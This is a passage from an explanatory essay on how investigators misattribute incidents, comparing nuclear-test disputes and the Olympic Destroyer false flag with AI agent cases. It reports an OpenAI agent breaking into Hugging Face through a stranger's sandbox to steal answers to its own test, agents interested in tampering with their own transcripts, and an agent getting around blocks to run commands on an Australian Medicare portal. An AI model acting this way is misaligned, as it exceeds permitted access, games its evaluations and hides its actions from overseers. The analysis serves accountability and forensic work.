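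The first presumption removes the advantage of hiding a damaging log. The third still requires some evidence, so the family could not win just by showing that AI models are hard to understand.

The directive is less useful for finding an unknown culprit, because a victim of an outside intrusion may not know whose agent it was and so may have no defendant to ask for evidence. The family, by contrast, already know which product they used and need help only with what went wrong. The directive also compensates only individuals, so the wholesaler in the bicycle shop example could not use it to recover business losses.

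### Thresholds that rise with the consequences

A vendor deciding whether to keep a log for another month needs less evidence than a government deciding whether to launch a strike. A simple calculation shows why. Let p be the probability that the suspect is guilty, H the harm of acting against an innocent suspect and D the harm of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has the lower expected harm if (1 − p) × H is less than p × D, which means

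p > H / (H + D)

The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If H is ten times D, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 percent. The table applies the formula to other steps, using invented weights.

| Step | H compared with D | Act if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve an account's logs for another month | 1 to 2,000 | 0.05% |
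| Suspend an account for a day | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| Name the suspect publicly | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Impose sanctions | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Use military force | 99 to 1 | 99% |

In the search of a million accounts, one test would justify preserving the logs of the 1,000 or so flagged accounts, although each has only a 0.1 percent chance of being the right one. A second independent test would justify suspending the one or two that remained, but not naming anyone. Preserving logs comes first because the later steps depend on them. Sardianos and colleagues point out that no effort after an incident can make up for records that nobody planned to keep.

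OpenAI followed a similar order in July. It contacted Hugging Face privately about the credentials and made a public announcement only after the two companies had compared their evidence. A mistaken private message would have done almost no harm.

A third test would bring the calculated probability to 99.9 percent, enough for any step in the table, but that figure assumes that the tests are independent and that no thief used the account. If there is a 5 percent chance that either assumption is wrong, investigators cannot be 99.9 percent sure of a conclusion that depends on both, and more tests of the same kind will not help. For sanctions or force, it would be better to have a separate team try to prove the attribution wrong, as Rid and Buchanan suggest when the stakes are high enough.

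The weights also depend on the suspect and on how many decisions a vendor makes. A one-day suspension might hardly affect a hobbyist but could stop a hospital's appointments. If a vendor suspends every account with at least a 20 percent chance of guilt, four in five of the accounts at that threshold will be innocent. That error rate may be tolerable when the vendor suspends ten accounts during an attack, but not when it suspends ten thousand a week.

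### Does waiting for certainty protect careful offenders?

High thresholds favour skilled operators, who leave less evidence than careless ones. Rid and Buchanan note that the most convincing evidence in the cases they studied usually came from operators' mistakes or their failure to consider what traces a method would leave. If governments publish their thresholds, attackers can also plan to stay just below them. Rid and Buchanan warn that attackers who face no real consequences may stop worrying about being identified. Political leaders may also have to decide before investigators have finished.

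Not every response to an attack requires the same certainty about who is responsible. A victim can block an attack without knowing who is behind it, and a vendor can suspend an account before it knows who was using it. Penalties can also deter operators even when any single attack will probably go untraced. If investigators have a 30 percent chance of tracing each attack, an operator who carries out ten has only about a 3 percent chance of escaping every time. This assumes that the chances are independent, but an operator who runs a model privately may escape all ten times for the same reason.

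The difficulty of catching careful offenders is a stronger argument for getting better evidence than for naming or punishing people on less evidence. A careful offender may leave no evidence pointing to anyone, in which case a lower threshold does not help. If the offender has planted evidence against someone else, a lower threshold makes the deception easier, because the planted evidence does not have to be as convincing. Governments could catch more of these offenders by getting better evidence, for example by requiring vendors to keep logs for longer or by penalising companies that withhold them.

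## How do false attributions arise?

Investigators can go wrong in four main ways. They may combine evidence from unrelated events, mistake one kind of source for another, name the wrong culprit, or find the right system but misunderstand what it was doing. American officials made more than one of these mistakes in August 1997, when they suspected Russia of a secret nuclear test.

### The tremor off Novaya Zemlya

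That summer, US satellites showed unusual activity at Russia's test site on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya. Technicians were lowering equipment, plugging holes and stringing cables. On 16 August, seismic stations recorded a small tremor in the region. CIA analysts told senior officials that it came from a nuclear explosion, according to RFE/RL. Arms Control Today reported that the US government publicly said the event had "explosive characteristics" but said it had not reached any conclusions. On 28 August, the Washington Times ran the headline "Russia suspected of nuclear testing".

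Sykes (1997), in *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, concludes that technicians at the Russian test site were probably preparing a subcritical experiment, in which chemical explosives blow apart nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The CTBT allows such experiments, and the United States carried out two in 1997. The preparations can look much like those for a bomb test. U.S. officials wrongly assumed that the activity at the site and the earthquake had the same cause.

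The tremor's location should have corrected them quickly. The prototype CTBT data centre in Virginia located it automatically within about an hour, and its analysts published a similar position a few days later. Richards and Kim (1997) report that the tremor was under the Kara Sea, about 100 kilometres from the test site, where the water is around 400 metres deep. Different models of the Earth's structure gave slightly different locations, but the area of uncertainty never reached land. On 21 August, a week before the newspaper story, the Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal faxed the same conclusion to the Pentagon.

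Seismologists also had to show that the tremor was an earthquake. The nearest station in the CTBT network, in northern Norway, was out of service after a power surge, so they used a Finnish station outside the network that had recorded earlier Soviet tests. The P-waves were weaker relative to the S-waves than in those tests, as they usually are in earthquakes. The gap between the arrivals of the two waves was also about eight seconds longer than for a 1990 test, so the tremor must have been farther from the station. *The 16 August 1997 Novaya Zemlya seismic event* uses the same kind of comparison to place the tremor at least 80 kilometres east of the test site. An aftershock followed about four hours later. Aftershocks are common after earthquakes, but a small explosion there would not have produced a detectable one.

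Some of the evidence for a nuclear test came from misreading the data. The Washington Times reported that the event's depth was zero, which would not fit an earthquake under the sea. But analysts had set the depth to zero because they had too little data to calculate it. The reported yield of 100 to 1,000 tons was also too high. Small events often register only at stations that receive unusually strong waves, so an average from those stations exaggerates the magnitude. Sykes corrected for this and lowered the magnitude from 3.9 to 3.25, which for an explosion would mean a yield of about 50 tons.

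Some officials tried to defend the theory of a nuclear test by suggesting that Russia might have exploded a bomb just after the earthquake, or two bombs under the seabed that caused the main tremor and the aftershock. In late September, a Pentagon official still called the event "unresolved". On 4 November, the CIA announced that the tremor was not nuclear and was almost certainly unrelated to the activity at the test site. Its panel of outside experts still would not say for certain whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion. Arms Control Today's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997) notes that the government took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test.

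Sykes, a supporter of the treaty, suspects that its opponents leaked the story to discredit it. But a hasty judgement would be enough to explain the original mistake. Defense Department officials had also treated three earlier small earthquakes near Novaya Zemlya as suspicious. A similar coincidence occurred in the United States on 12 September, when a magnitude 4 earthquake struck directly under the Nevada test site during preparations for a subcritical experiment there.

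### The disputed North Korean test

In May 2010, monitoring stations in South Korea, Japan and Russia detected an unusual set of radioactive materials. De Geer (2012), in *Radionuclide Evidence for Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in North Korea in April/May 2010*, concluded that the materials came from a secret nuclear test.

The most important evidence was barium-140 on air filters in Okinawa. It forms when xenon-140, a gas with a half-life of about 14 seconds, decays. De Geer reasoned that the gas must have escaped almost immediately after fission and then turned into barium in the open air. A large reactor accident could also release barium, but it would also release materials such as iodine-131, which the stations did not find. The winds had passed over North Korea. Barium-140 decays into lanthanum-140, so De Geer used the ratio of the two to date the fission to 10 or 11 May.

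According to Scientific American's *Isotopes Hint at North Korean Nuclear Weapons Tests in 2010*, De Geer proposed that North Korea had conducted two tests, one in April and one in May, with yields of 50 to 200 tons. No seismic station had reported either one. De Geer cited an estimate that an explosion of up to about 50 tons in North Korea could go unnoticed abroad, even without a cavity to muffle it.

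That estimate described what a monitoring network could generally be expected to detect, and it was far too high for the five days in question. In *Seismological Constraints on Proposed Low-Yield Nuclear Testing in Particular Regions*, Schaff, Kim and Richards (2012) searched the records of a sensitive station in north-eastern China for those days. They used recordings of North Korea's 2006 and 2009 tests as templates, sliding each along the data to look for the same pattern of waves. In a trial, the 2006 template found the 2009 test with a match nearly ten times the background level. On the five days, the best match with the 2009 template was about seven times the background level, and the two templates gave their best matches at different times. Schaff and colleagues concluded that no explosion above about one ton occurred near the test site on those days, unless something had muffled it.

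Richards told State of the Planet (2012), a Columbia University news site, that a false alarm could start a war. But the search did not explain the barium, and it covered events only up to the end of 11 May. In 2015, the seismologists Zhang and Wen reported a tiny tremor less than nine minutes after that. They placed it within a kilometre of earlier nuclear tests and identified it as an explosion of about three tons. Its timing was also consistent with De Geer's dating, because his two-day window covered only one standard deviation.

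Kim, Richards and colleagues disagreed in *Evaluation of a Seismic Event, 12 May 2010, in North Korea*. They placed the tremor 4 to 10 kilometres from the 2009 test and found that its P/S ratio looked like an earthquake's. Their classifier correctly sorted all 12 earthquakes and 12 explosions used to build it, and had an estimated error rate of about 1 percent. But they built it with records from a station that had no usable data on the tremor, then applied it to records from other stations.

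That step was risky. Kim and colleagues built a second classifier with data from a temporary seismic network and tried it on the first station's records. It mistook about half the earthquakes for explosions, which they blamed on poor data and too few examples. They did not claim to have rigorously proved that the tremor was an earthquake, and they noted that an unusual type of explosion might not fit either of their groups.

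*Reexamination confirming additional seismic evidence* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion using data from one of the same networks. It places the tremor within 2 kilometres of the 2009 test and classifies it as a small explosion. It also recommends classifying events separately for each station, because the differences between earthquakes and explosions vary by station.

The case therefore remains unresolved. De Geer's yield estimate was probably wrong, but North Korea may still have carried out a much smaller test. The tremor and the radioactive material could also have separate causes, as the tremor and the activity at Novaya Zemlya did. De Geer had cited a North Korean announcement of successful nuclear fusion as supporting evidence, but 38 North's *The Great 2010 DPRK Nuclear Test Debate Continues* (2015) weakens that evidence by pointing out that news of the announcement appeared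 more than seven hours before the tremor. 38 North also describes satellite images of the test site as inconclusive.

### The forged clues in Olympic Destroyer

Nobody planted the evidence in either nuclear case, but in February 2018 attackers deliberately left false clues in Olympic Destroyer, a program that disrupted the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. According to Cisco Talos, it reportedly knocked the Games' website offline, so people could not print their tickets, and the Wi-Fi failed for reporters at the opening ceremony.

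The data-wiping code closely resembled code used by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea. The security company Kaspersky then found what looked like much stronger evidence in the program's Rich header, a hidden record of the tools used to build it. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's first result, a "100% match" with Lazarus software and no match with any other file the company knew.

Kaspersky researchers then found that the header did not fit the rest of the program, and concluded that someone had deliberately copied it from Lazarus software. Axios' *Olympic Destroyer malware a false flag operation* (2018) describes another inconsistency. The passwords protecting the software in the North Korean attacks were all longer than 30 characters, but Olympic Destroyer's was "123".

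Other clues suggested different attackers. SecurityWeek reported that the security company Intezer found code linked to China, while Kaspersky found evidence suggesting that Sofacy, a group widely believed to work for the Russian government, was responsible. Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) had warned within days of the attack that so many unrelated similarities might be a sign of deception.

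How strongly a perfect match points to an attacker depends on how hard the matching feature is to forge. Suppose Lazarus would always leave this header, and one in 20 other possible attackers would forge it. The likelihood ratio is then 1 / 0.05, or 20, however exact the match is. Kaspersky's first comparison showed that the header was unique to Lazarus, but didn't rule out that another attacker had forged it.

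Exposing the forgery removed the best evidence against North Korea without identifying the real attacker. In principle, even Lazarus could have planted a clumsy forgery to make itself look framed. Rascagneres and Lee of Cisco argued that the software could not identify the attacker without other intelligence. They also warned that the real attacker could cite mistaken accusations when denying responsibility. Britain publicly blamed Russia in October 2020, according to sources listed in CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)*, a page from a NATO-affiliated research centre.

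### How the same mistakes could happen with agents

| Mistake | Earlier example | Possible example with an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong event | Officials linked the Kara Sea tremor to work at the test site | A bad update crashes a server while an agent happens to be visiting it |
| Wrong kind of source | CIA analysts took an earthquake for an explosion | Investigators take a person's script for an agent's work |
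| Wrong culprit | Planted clues linked Olympic Destroyer to Lazarus | A vendor blames a customer whose account someone has stolen |
| Right system, wrong intent | Officials took preparations for a permitted experiment as signs of a bomb test | Investigators take an agent cheating on a test for a spy |

Shared infrastructure can make two separate events look like one. If the bicycle shop and a criminal used the same cloud provider, the wholesaler might see price checks and an attack coming from the same address and blame the shop for both. Attackers can also hide behind an innocent party's machine. Before OpenAI's agent entered Hugging Face's systems, it took over a sandbox run by another company's customer and used it as a base, according to a Hugging Face timeline quoted in security expert Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). An investigator who traced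 the attack only as far as the sandbox would have accused the customer. Hugging Face recovered some of the agent's logs from that machine and used them to reconstruct the attack.

If someone has stolen a vendor account, investigators may have reason to doubt that the customer is responsible, for example because the session came from an unfamiliar place or was unlike the customer's usual work. If an instruction planted in a web page hijacked an agent, investigators can identify the right session, model and account, and the operator may still have done nothing wrong. The operator could struggle to prove that the instruction caused the attack if the vendor has deleted the session and the page has changed.

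Style can make unrelated attackers look alike. It can also make one attacker look like several because, as Conscia points out, an agent may choose different methods for each victim. The name an agent gives itself can be as misleading as the copied header in Olympic Destroyer. Investigators should look for details that a forger would not have known, such as the unpublished material that Hugging Face matched with the scripts found online.

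### False flags made with AI

Conscia expects AI to make deliberate deception easier. Instead of studying and imitating another group by hand, an operator could tell an agent to do it, and the agent could keep up the imitation across many attacks. Conscia calls this "attribution poisoning" when it distorts the evidence analysts rely on. The risk is greater if defenders also use AI to group and classify attacks, because forged examples could cause their systems to misclassify later attacks.

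This is a forecast by Conscia, a security company, which does not cite a case in which it has happened. The decoy experiment by Pasquini and colleagues partly supports it, since agents usually gave a false model name when told to. Imitating a whole group would be harder. Kaspersky exposed the imitation in Olympic Destroyer because one copied detail did not fit the rest of the program, and a capable agent might notice and fix such a mistake. It would have much more trouble changing records held by a victim, vendor or cloud provider that it had not broken into.

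Agents may also falsify evidence without being told to. According to ChinaTalk, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that at least a fifth of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were interested in tampering with their own transcripts to hide what they had done. Attempts at concealment could mislead investigators even if the agents do not intend to frame anyone.

### What if the model had been Chinese?

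Schneier asks readers to imagine that the model behind the Hugging Face intrusion had come from a Chinese company. "This would be an international crisis," he writes. The intrusion would have looked like espionage, because the agent stole credentials, worked from a stranger's machine and encrypted much of its code.

The only customer content the agent accessed was five datasets that seemed to be related to tests of hacking ability. Hugging Face later concluded that the agent had been trying to steal the answers to its own test. A spy with the same access would probably have looked for more. But a government might also want a collection of ways to exploit software, so the choice of files alone would not have ruled out espionage.

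The explanations Hugging Face first suggested did not include an accident, and OpenAI did not publicly accept responsibility for another five days. If the early clues had pointed to China, politicians and reporters could have spent those days discussing a Chinese attack.

A Chinese company could have explained the accident just as OpenAI did, but American officials would have had less reason to believe it. In 1997, Russia correctly said that the tremor was an earthquake under the Kara Sea, but US officials took months to rule out a nuclear test, even though they could check the claim against Norwegian and Finnish records. No comparable independent network records what happens inside an AI company's tests, so the Chinese company's own logs would have been the main evidence of an accident.

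The use of a Chinese model in an attack would also be poor evidence that the attacker was Chinese if the model's weights were public, because criminals in any country could use it. Hugging Face itself used a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, to analyse the attack, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) cites to criticise the simple view that Chinese models are a threat. In July 2026, experts expected open models, especially Chinese ones, to be capable of similar attacks within months, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

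Schneier is probably right that many people would have accused China, but it is less certain that a serious crisis would have followed. The damage was limited, and governments often respond slowly to hacking. Britain made its accusation over Olympic Destroyer more than two years after the attack. The 1997 dispute led to questions from Washington and a Russian demand for an apology, but not to military action. The danger would be much greater if an agent disabled a power grid or a military system during an existing confrontation, when leaders might feel they had to respond before anyone had examined the logs.

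The same mistake could happen in the other direction. ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese commentary described the Hugging Face incident as another case of dangerous American AI out of control. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese company instead, the Chinese government would have had to decide whether to believe OpenAI's account that the agents were only trying to pass a test.

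## Why do attributions stay contested?

The dispute over the Kara Sea tremor lasted less than three months, because seismologists outside the US government had good records of it and the CIA eventually agreed with them. Other disputes have stayed open for years, one of them for more than four decades. In some of them, the public evidence is too weak to decide between two explanations, and better evidence may exist that its owners won't publish.

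### The double flash of 1979

Just before 1 a.m. Greenwich time on 22 September 1979, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash of light, the pattern a nuclear explosion produces in the air. The first flash lasts about a millisecond and ends when the opaque shock wave hides the fireball. As the shock wave expands and cools, it becomes transparent, and the fireball shines through for much longer. Vela satellites had recorded 41 earlier double flashes, and other evidence had confirmed each one as a nuclear explosion. This one looked like a bomb of 2 or 3 kilotons.

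The satellite could only place the flash somewhere in an area that included parts of the South Atlantic and Indian Oceans, southern Africa and a little of Antarctica. According to a National Security Council paper from October, the intelligence agencies had high confidence that the flash was a small nuclear explosion in the atmosphere. American planes searched the air for fallout but found none.

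President Carter's science adviser then appointed a panel of outside scientists under Jack Ruina, an engineer at MIT. The readings from the satellite's two light sensors should have stayed in proportion for a distant source, but during the second flash they did not. The panel took this as a sign that the light had come from something close to the satellite. It suggested that a tiny meteoroid had knocked debris off the satellite, which then reflected sunlight into the sensors. In 1980 the panel concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion, although it could not rule one out.

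The panel had some reason to be cautious. The satellite was ten years old and past its design life, and another of its sensors had failed. The record of 41 out of 41 was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because other countries had tested bombs in the air during many of those years, and by 1979 only China still did.

Many government analysts disagreed with the panel. The Defense Intelligence Agency thought a nuclear explosion was the better explanation. The Naval Research Laboratory wrote a report, which stayed secret, on signals recorded by underwater microphones that could have come from the ocean near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands.

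A finding that the flash was nuclear would have put Carter in a difficult position. The main suspects were Israel and South Africa, acting separately or together. Carter had brokered the peace treaty between Israel and Egypt six months earlier, and he was about to run for re-election. Both suspects had joined the Limited Test Ban Treaty, so a test in the atmosphere would have broken it, and American law could have required sanctions. In a February 1980 diary entry, which he published in 2010, Carter wrote that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb near the southern end of Africa. The entry does not show that he influenced the panel, whose members included eminent physicists. But suspicion was hard to avoid, because the White House had chosen the panel and published its conclusion while much of the contrary evidence stayed classified.

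De Geer, who also argued that North Korea had tested in 2010, re-examined the case with Christopher Wright in two papers. In 2017 they pointed out that the two sensors had also disagreed during the second flash of every confirmed explosion this satellite had recorded, though later in the flash. They added that most debris from a collision would have flown away from the sensors' field of view. In 2018 they turned to iodine-131 that an American researcher had measured in the thyroid glands of Australian sheep. Iodine-131 has a half-life of eight days, so it could not have come from China's most recent atmospheric test, nine months before the flash. De Geer and Wright found that winds could have carried fallout from the southern Indian Ocean to where the sheep had grazed. They also used declassified letters that describe the Navy's sound recordings.

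The iodine alone would be weak evidence, because hospitals and reactors can release it too. But a meteoroid would not explain the iodine or the sounds. If all three pieces of evidence are reliable, a nuclear test is the more likely explanation. Outsiders still cannot properly check the underwater evidence, because they know it mainly from secondhand descriptions.

The case against a particular state is weaker still. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons and opened its records to international inspectors in the early 1990s. By its account, it could not have had a working bomb until November 1979. Israel, which has never confirmed or denied having nuclear weapons, is the leading suspect partly because South Africa let inspectors in.

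### Soviet tests and the 150-kiloton limit

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep their underground tests below 150 kilotons. Ten years later, the Reagan administration told Congress that Soviet testing was a "likely violation" of that limit. The disagreement was about how to convert a test's seismic magnitude into a yield; nobody disputed who had exploded the bombs or where.

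Using the Nevada formula for a test in eastern Kazakhstan could more than triple the estimated yield. Under the Kazakhstan formula, a 150-kiloton test should have a magnitude of 6.08, which the Nevada formula would convert to about 510 kilotons. The formulas differ because hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of the energy of P-waves, while the older, colder rock under Kazakhstan lets more of it through. American officials knew this and corrected for some of the difference, but seismologists argued that they had not corrected enough. Correcting for half of it would still make a legal 150-kiloton test look like one of about 280 kilotons.

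Sykes, who later investigated the Kara Sea tremor, looked for a measurement that depended less on the deep rock. In 1984 he and Inés Cifuentes used surface waves to estimate the yields of the larger Soviet tests since 1976. The seven largest were nearly identical and all close to 150 kilotons, as one would expect if Soviet engineers were designing bombs to stay within the limit. The CIA reportedly lowered its estimates by about a fifth in 1986, but the administration kept reporting likely violations.

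Each side could point to the other's motives. The administration opposed a complete test ban, and Soviet cheating would have been a good argument against one. Many of the seismologists who defended the Soviet record supported a ban. These motives had no bearing on the physics, but people who could not follow the calculations had to decide which experts to trust.

The two governments finally carried out a joint experiment. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. Each team lowered a cable into a hole near the bomb, where the shock wave crushed it from the bottom up, and the rate at which the cable shortened gave the yield. This method depended on the rock close to the bomb, which scientists could sample, rather than on the hundreds of kilometres of rock between the bomb and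 a seismic station. Both explosions were between 100 and 150 kilotons. Seismologists could then compare the seismic magnitude of a Soviet explosion with a yield that American scientists had measured themselves, and the result supported the larger correction.

The treaty took effect in 1990, after the two sides agreed on new rules for measuring yields. SWP's *China’s Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, blames the long delay on mistrust and allegations of cheating, and estimates that each country carried out about 300 more underground tests in the meantime. The joint experiment worked because both governments had agreed on the method before they knew the result. It also required the suspect to explode another bomb next to the accuser's equipment, which investigators cannot arrange for a single event from years ago.

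### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had carried out secret nuclear tests, including one on 22 June 2020. As Liang notes, the United States had never directly accused China of violating its obligations as a signatory of the CTBT. A 2019 report had said only that China "probably" carried out tests or experiments in 2018.

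Eleven days later, Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 tremor at 9:18 Greenwich time from China's test site at Lop Nur, about 720 kilometres away. He saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than "a singular explosion", according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). Yeaw also said China had used decoupling to hide the explosion's size. A Chinese spokesman called the accusation "completely groundless" and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

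The CTBTO made two statements that are easy to misread. On the day of DiNanno's speech, it said its stations had not detected any event on 22 June 2020 consistent with a nuclear weapon test. On 17 February, it said they had detected two very small seismic events, 12 seconds apart. The statements are compatible because the first responded to an allegation of tests of hundreds of tons, while the second described events far below the 500 tons the network can reliably detect. Floyd added that nobody could confidently assess the cause from these data alone. The statements therefore neither cleared China nor supported the accusation.

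NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that monitors nuclear tests, also found a small signal at 9:18. The P-waves were strong compared with the S-waves, as they usually are in explosions. But NORSAR warned that earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. It would neither confirm nor refute the American claim. Ben Dando, its head of seismology, told Brumfiel that the signal was weak and could still have been a natural event.

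Relying on a single station also makes the location uncertain. Even if the station measures the distance well, a two-degree error in the direction puts the estimated position about 25 kilometres off at this range. NORSAR could therefore place the event only in the region of Lop Nur. SWP places it beneath the test site, which is more precise than NORSAR's analysis allows.

Experts also disagree about the second signal. SWP suggests that it came from the collapse of the underground cavity in which China had exploded the bomb, which would fit Yeaw's description of a single explosion. However, decoupling works best when the cavity walls hold, so a collapse would itself need explaining. Small earthquakes can also follow one another within seconds. SWP argues that the double signal matches neither natural earthquakes nor typical mine blasts, but NORSAR would not rule out an earthquake.

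### How large could it have been?

The formula for hard rock in eastern Kazakhstan converts a magnitude of 2.75 to a yield of roughly 5 tons if the bomb was in a tight hole. The National Research Council's version for small events gives 20 tons. Decoupling would raise either figure, depending on the rock and the shape of the cavity. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, reports factors of about 5 to 10 for long, tunnel-like cavities. The other factors in the table come from the National Research Council and are for small explosions in hard rock and for the American test in salt.

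| Type of explosion | Reduction in signal | Yield, original formula | Yield, small-event formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight hole | None | 5 tons | 20 tons |
| Tunnel-like cavity | 5 to 10 times | 27 to 54 tons | 100 to 200 tons |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 times | 110 to 220 tons | 400 to 800 tons |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 times | 380 tons | 1,400 tons |

The same tremor could therefore have come from an explosion of anywhere from 5 tons to more than a kiloton. According to SWP, the State Department estimates a yield of 10 tons without decoupling, which SWP converts to 200 to 400 tons with decoupling. Dando suggested a yield of perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons and possibly a kiloton if China had used a large cavity.

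The figures for salt are probably the least relevant. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez consider the site suitable for decoupling because it lies in a salt lake. But Liang points out that China carried out its known tests there in granite and other rock, and the National Research Council found too little salt at the site for a large cavity.

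The magnitude is also uncertain. The formulas use body-wave magnitude, which analysts normally average over many distant stations, and a value from one nearby station may not be equivalent. An error of 0.3 would change the estimated yield by a factor of 2 to 2.5. Larger errors are possible. Sykes's correction lowered the magnitude of the Kara Sea tremor by 0.65, and an error of that size would change the Chinese yield estimate by a factor of about 4.5 to 7.

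Catalogues can differ even on tremors larger than the alleged test. Rodgers and Bermudez mention one from the same day that the US Geological Survey recorded about 200 kilometres from the test site, with a magnitude of 4.1 and a depth of 10 kilometres. The CTBTO's bulletin lists an event in the same minute, almost certainly the same one, with a magnitude of 3.87 and a depth of zero. Nobody has suggested that this tremor was the alleged test, which came more than an hour earlier and was much smaller.

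Even an exact magnitude would not show what caused the tremor. SWP argues that the explosion was probably nuclear because 200 to 400 tons is more than China would need for a permitted experiment with chemical explosives. This reasoning is circular, because the yield reaches hundreds of tons only if China muffled the explosion in a cavity, and the main reason to think so is the belief that China was hiding a nuclear test. Without a cavity, the same signal would fit a chemical explosion of 5 to 20 tons, or a small earthquake.

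### Looking for better evidence

Kitov, a seismologist, looked for smaller events by reprocessing CTBTO data from 21 to 23 June 2020. The organisation's standard bulletin lists one event in the area for those days, and its coverage of the wider region is incomplete below about magnitude 4. Kitov searched the data for waves similar to those recorded from 76 earlier events and found 30 events, 12 of them on 22 June. Twenty of the 30 occurred between 6 a.m. and 3 p.m., and only one between midnight and 6 a.m. Kitov takes this as a hint that most of them came from open-pit mines and other industry, since earthquakes don't cluster in working hours.

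This result supports neither side. A computer assembled the 30 events, analysts have not yet reviewed them, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the 9:18 signal. The method finds an event only if it happened within several kilometres of a template for nearby stations, or within tens of kilometres for distant ones. Kitov chose the templates from a grid with points 1.5 degrees (more than 100 kilometres) apart. As one would expect, the new events were mainly in places with a history of activity, and the method could have missed a test in a quiet spot. When Schaff and colleagues looked for a North Korean test in 2010, they had recordings of real nuclear explosions at the same site to use as templates.

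Kitov's search does give an idea of the base rate. If a dozen small events happen in the area on an ordinary day, one more tremor is not remarkable. The accusation then has to rest on the tremor's location and the shape of its waves, both of which a single station measures poorly.

Satellite images did not help either. Rodgers and Bermudez of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) compared pictures of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They point out that China could have used another part of the site, or that a test in those tunnels might have left nothing visible from above. Later pictures show new roads, tunnels and explosives stores, but SWP notes similar construction at the American and Russian sites. The United States carries out permitted experiments in tunnels at its former test site, so activity there is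 not evidence of a banned test.

Radioactive xenon could have shown that the explosion was nuclear, but any from June 2020 would have decayed long before the United States made its accusation more than five years later. US officials have publicly cited only seismic readings.

Even a full Chinese account might not end the argument. According to Rodgers and Bermudez, the CTBT contains no agreed definition of a nuclear test. The United States interprets the treaty as banning any explosion with a self-sustaining chain reaction, however small. Rodgers and Bermudez also consider the possibility that a safety experiment accidentally released nuclear energy. The United States had such accidents, including one in 1957 that yielded 500 tons. If something similar happened at Lop Nur, the United States could believe that China had carried out a nuclear test while China believed it had not.

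### The Medicare portal

In the nuclear cases, the main question was whether an explosion had happened or how large it was. When an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website in June 2026, the company admitted the agent was its own. People argued instead about whether the agent had hacked the site.

The site was a public portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. In *Press conference* (2026), held on 24 September, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that OpenAI researchers had asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. The agent ran into repeated blocks and found a way around them. It then reached public and non-public files on the portal and wrote files to an internal server. Albanese said that investigators had found no evidence that the agent had accessed personal information.

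A day later, *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) offered a more innocent explanation. An analysis on social media had suggested that the agent used an entrance open to guests. Recorded Future News checked this against old copies of the portal's code in the Internet Archive. The code sent anyone looking for statistics to an address that required no password. It also listed internal file names, which might explain how the agent had found them. The portal had been saving temporary chart images since at least 2018, so the files on the server might have been charts the portal produced automatically. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, doubted that this was a hack "in the normal sense of the term".

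The archived code was good evidence because neither OpenAI nor the government could have changed it after the dispute began. But it showed only how the portal normally worked, not what the agent had done there. OpenAI and the government had not released the agent's logs, and the portal was offline, so researchers could not test their explanation.

Later evidence makes that explanation look incomplete. On 28 September, OpenAI admitted in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that its models had accessed Australian government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" and apologised. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) quotes a more detailed email that OpenAI had sent on 10 September to Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal. According to the email, the model had run instructions on the server through the portal's public reporting page, without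 needing to log in. It had read parts of internal program files and settings, and had created a small test file on the server and read it back. Five days after the email, the agency's security staff confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability.

An open guest entrance would explain why the agent needed no password, but not why the server carried out the agent's instructions, nor the test file, which is not a chart. The researchers were probably right about the entrance but wrong to think it might explain everything. The "repeated blocks" may also have been on another site, since Information Age reports that the agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. If the blocks were there, the Medicare portal's code has no bearing on them.

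OpenAI's email is fairly strong evidence because the company had no obvious reason to exaggerate what its model had done. Outsiders still have to rely on the company's summary of its own logs, however. The agency's check showed that the vulnerability existed, but not that the agent had used it. The documents a minister tabled in parliament in November are almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, according to Information Age, so they contain more about who knew of the incident than about each step the agent took.

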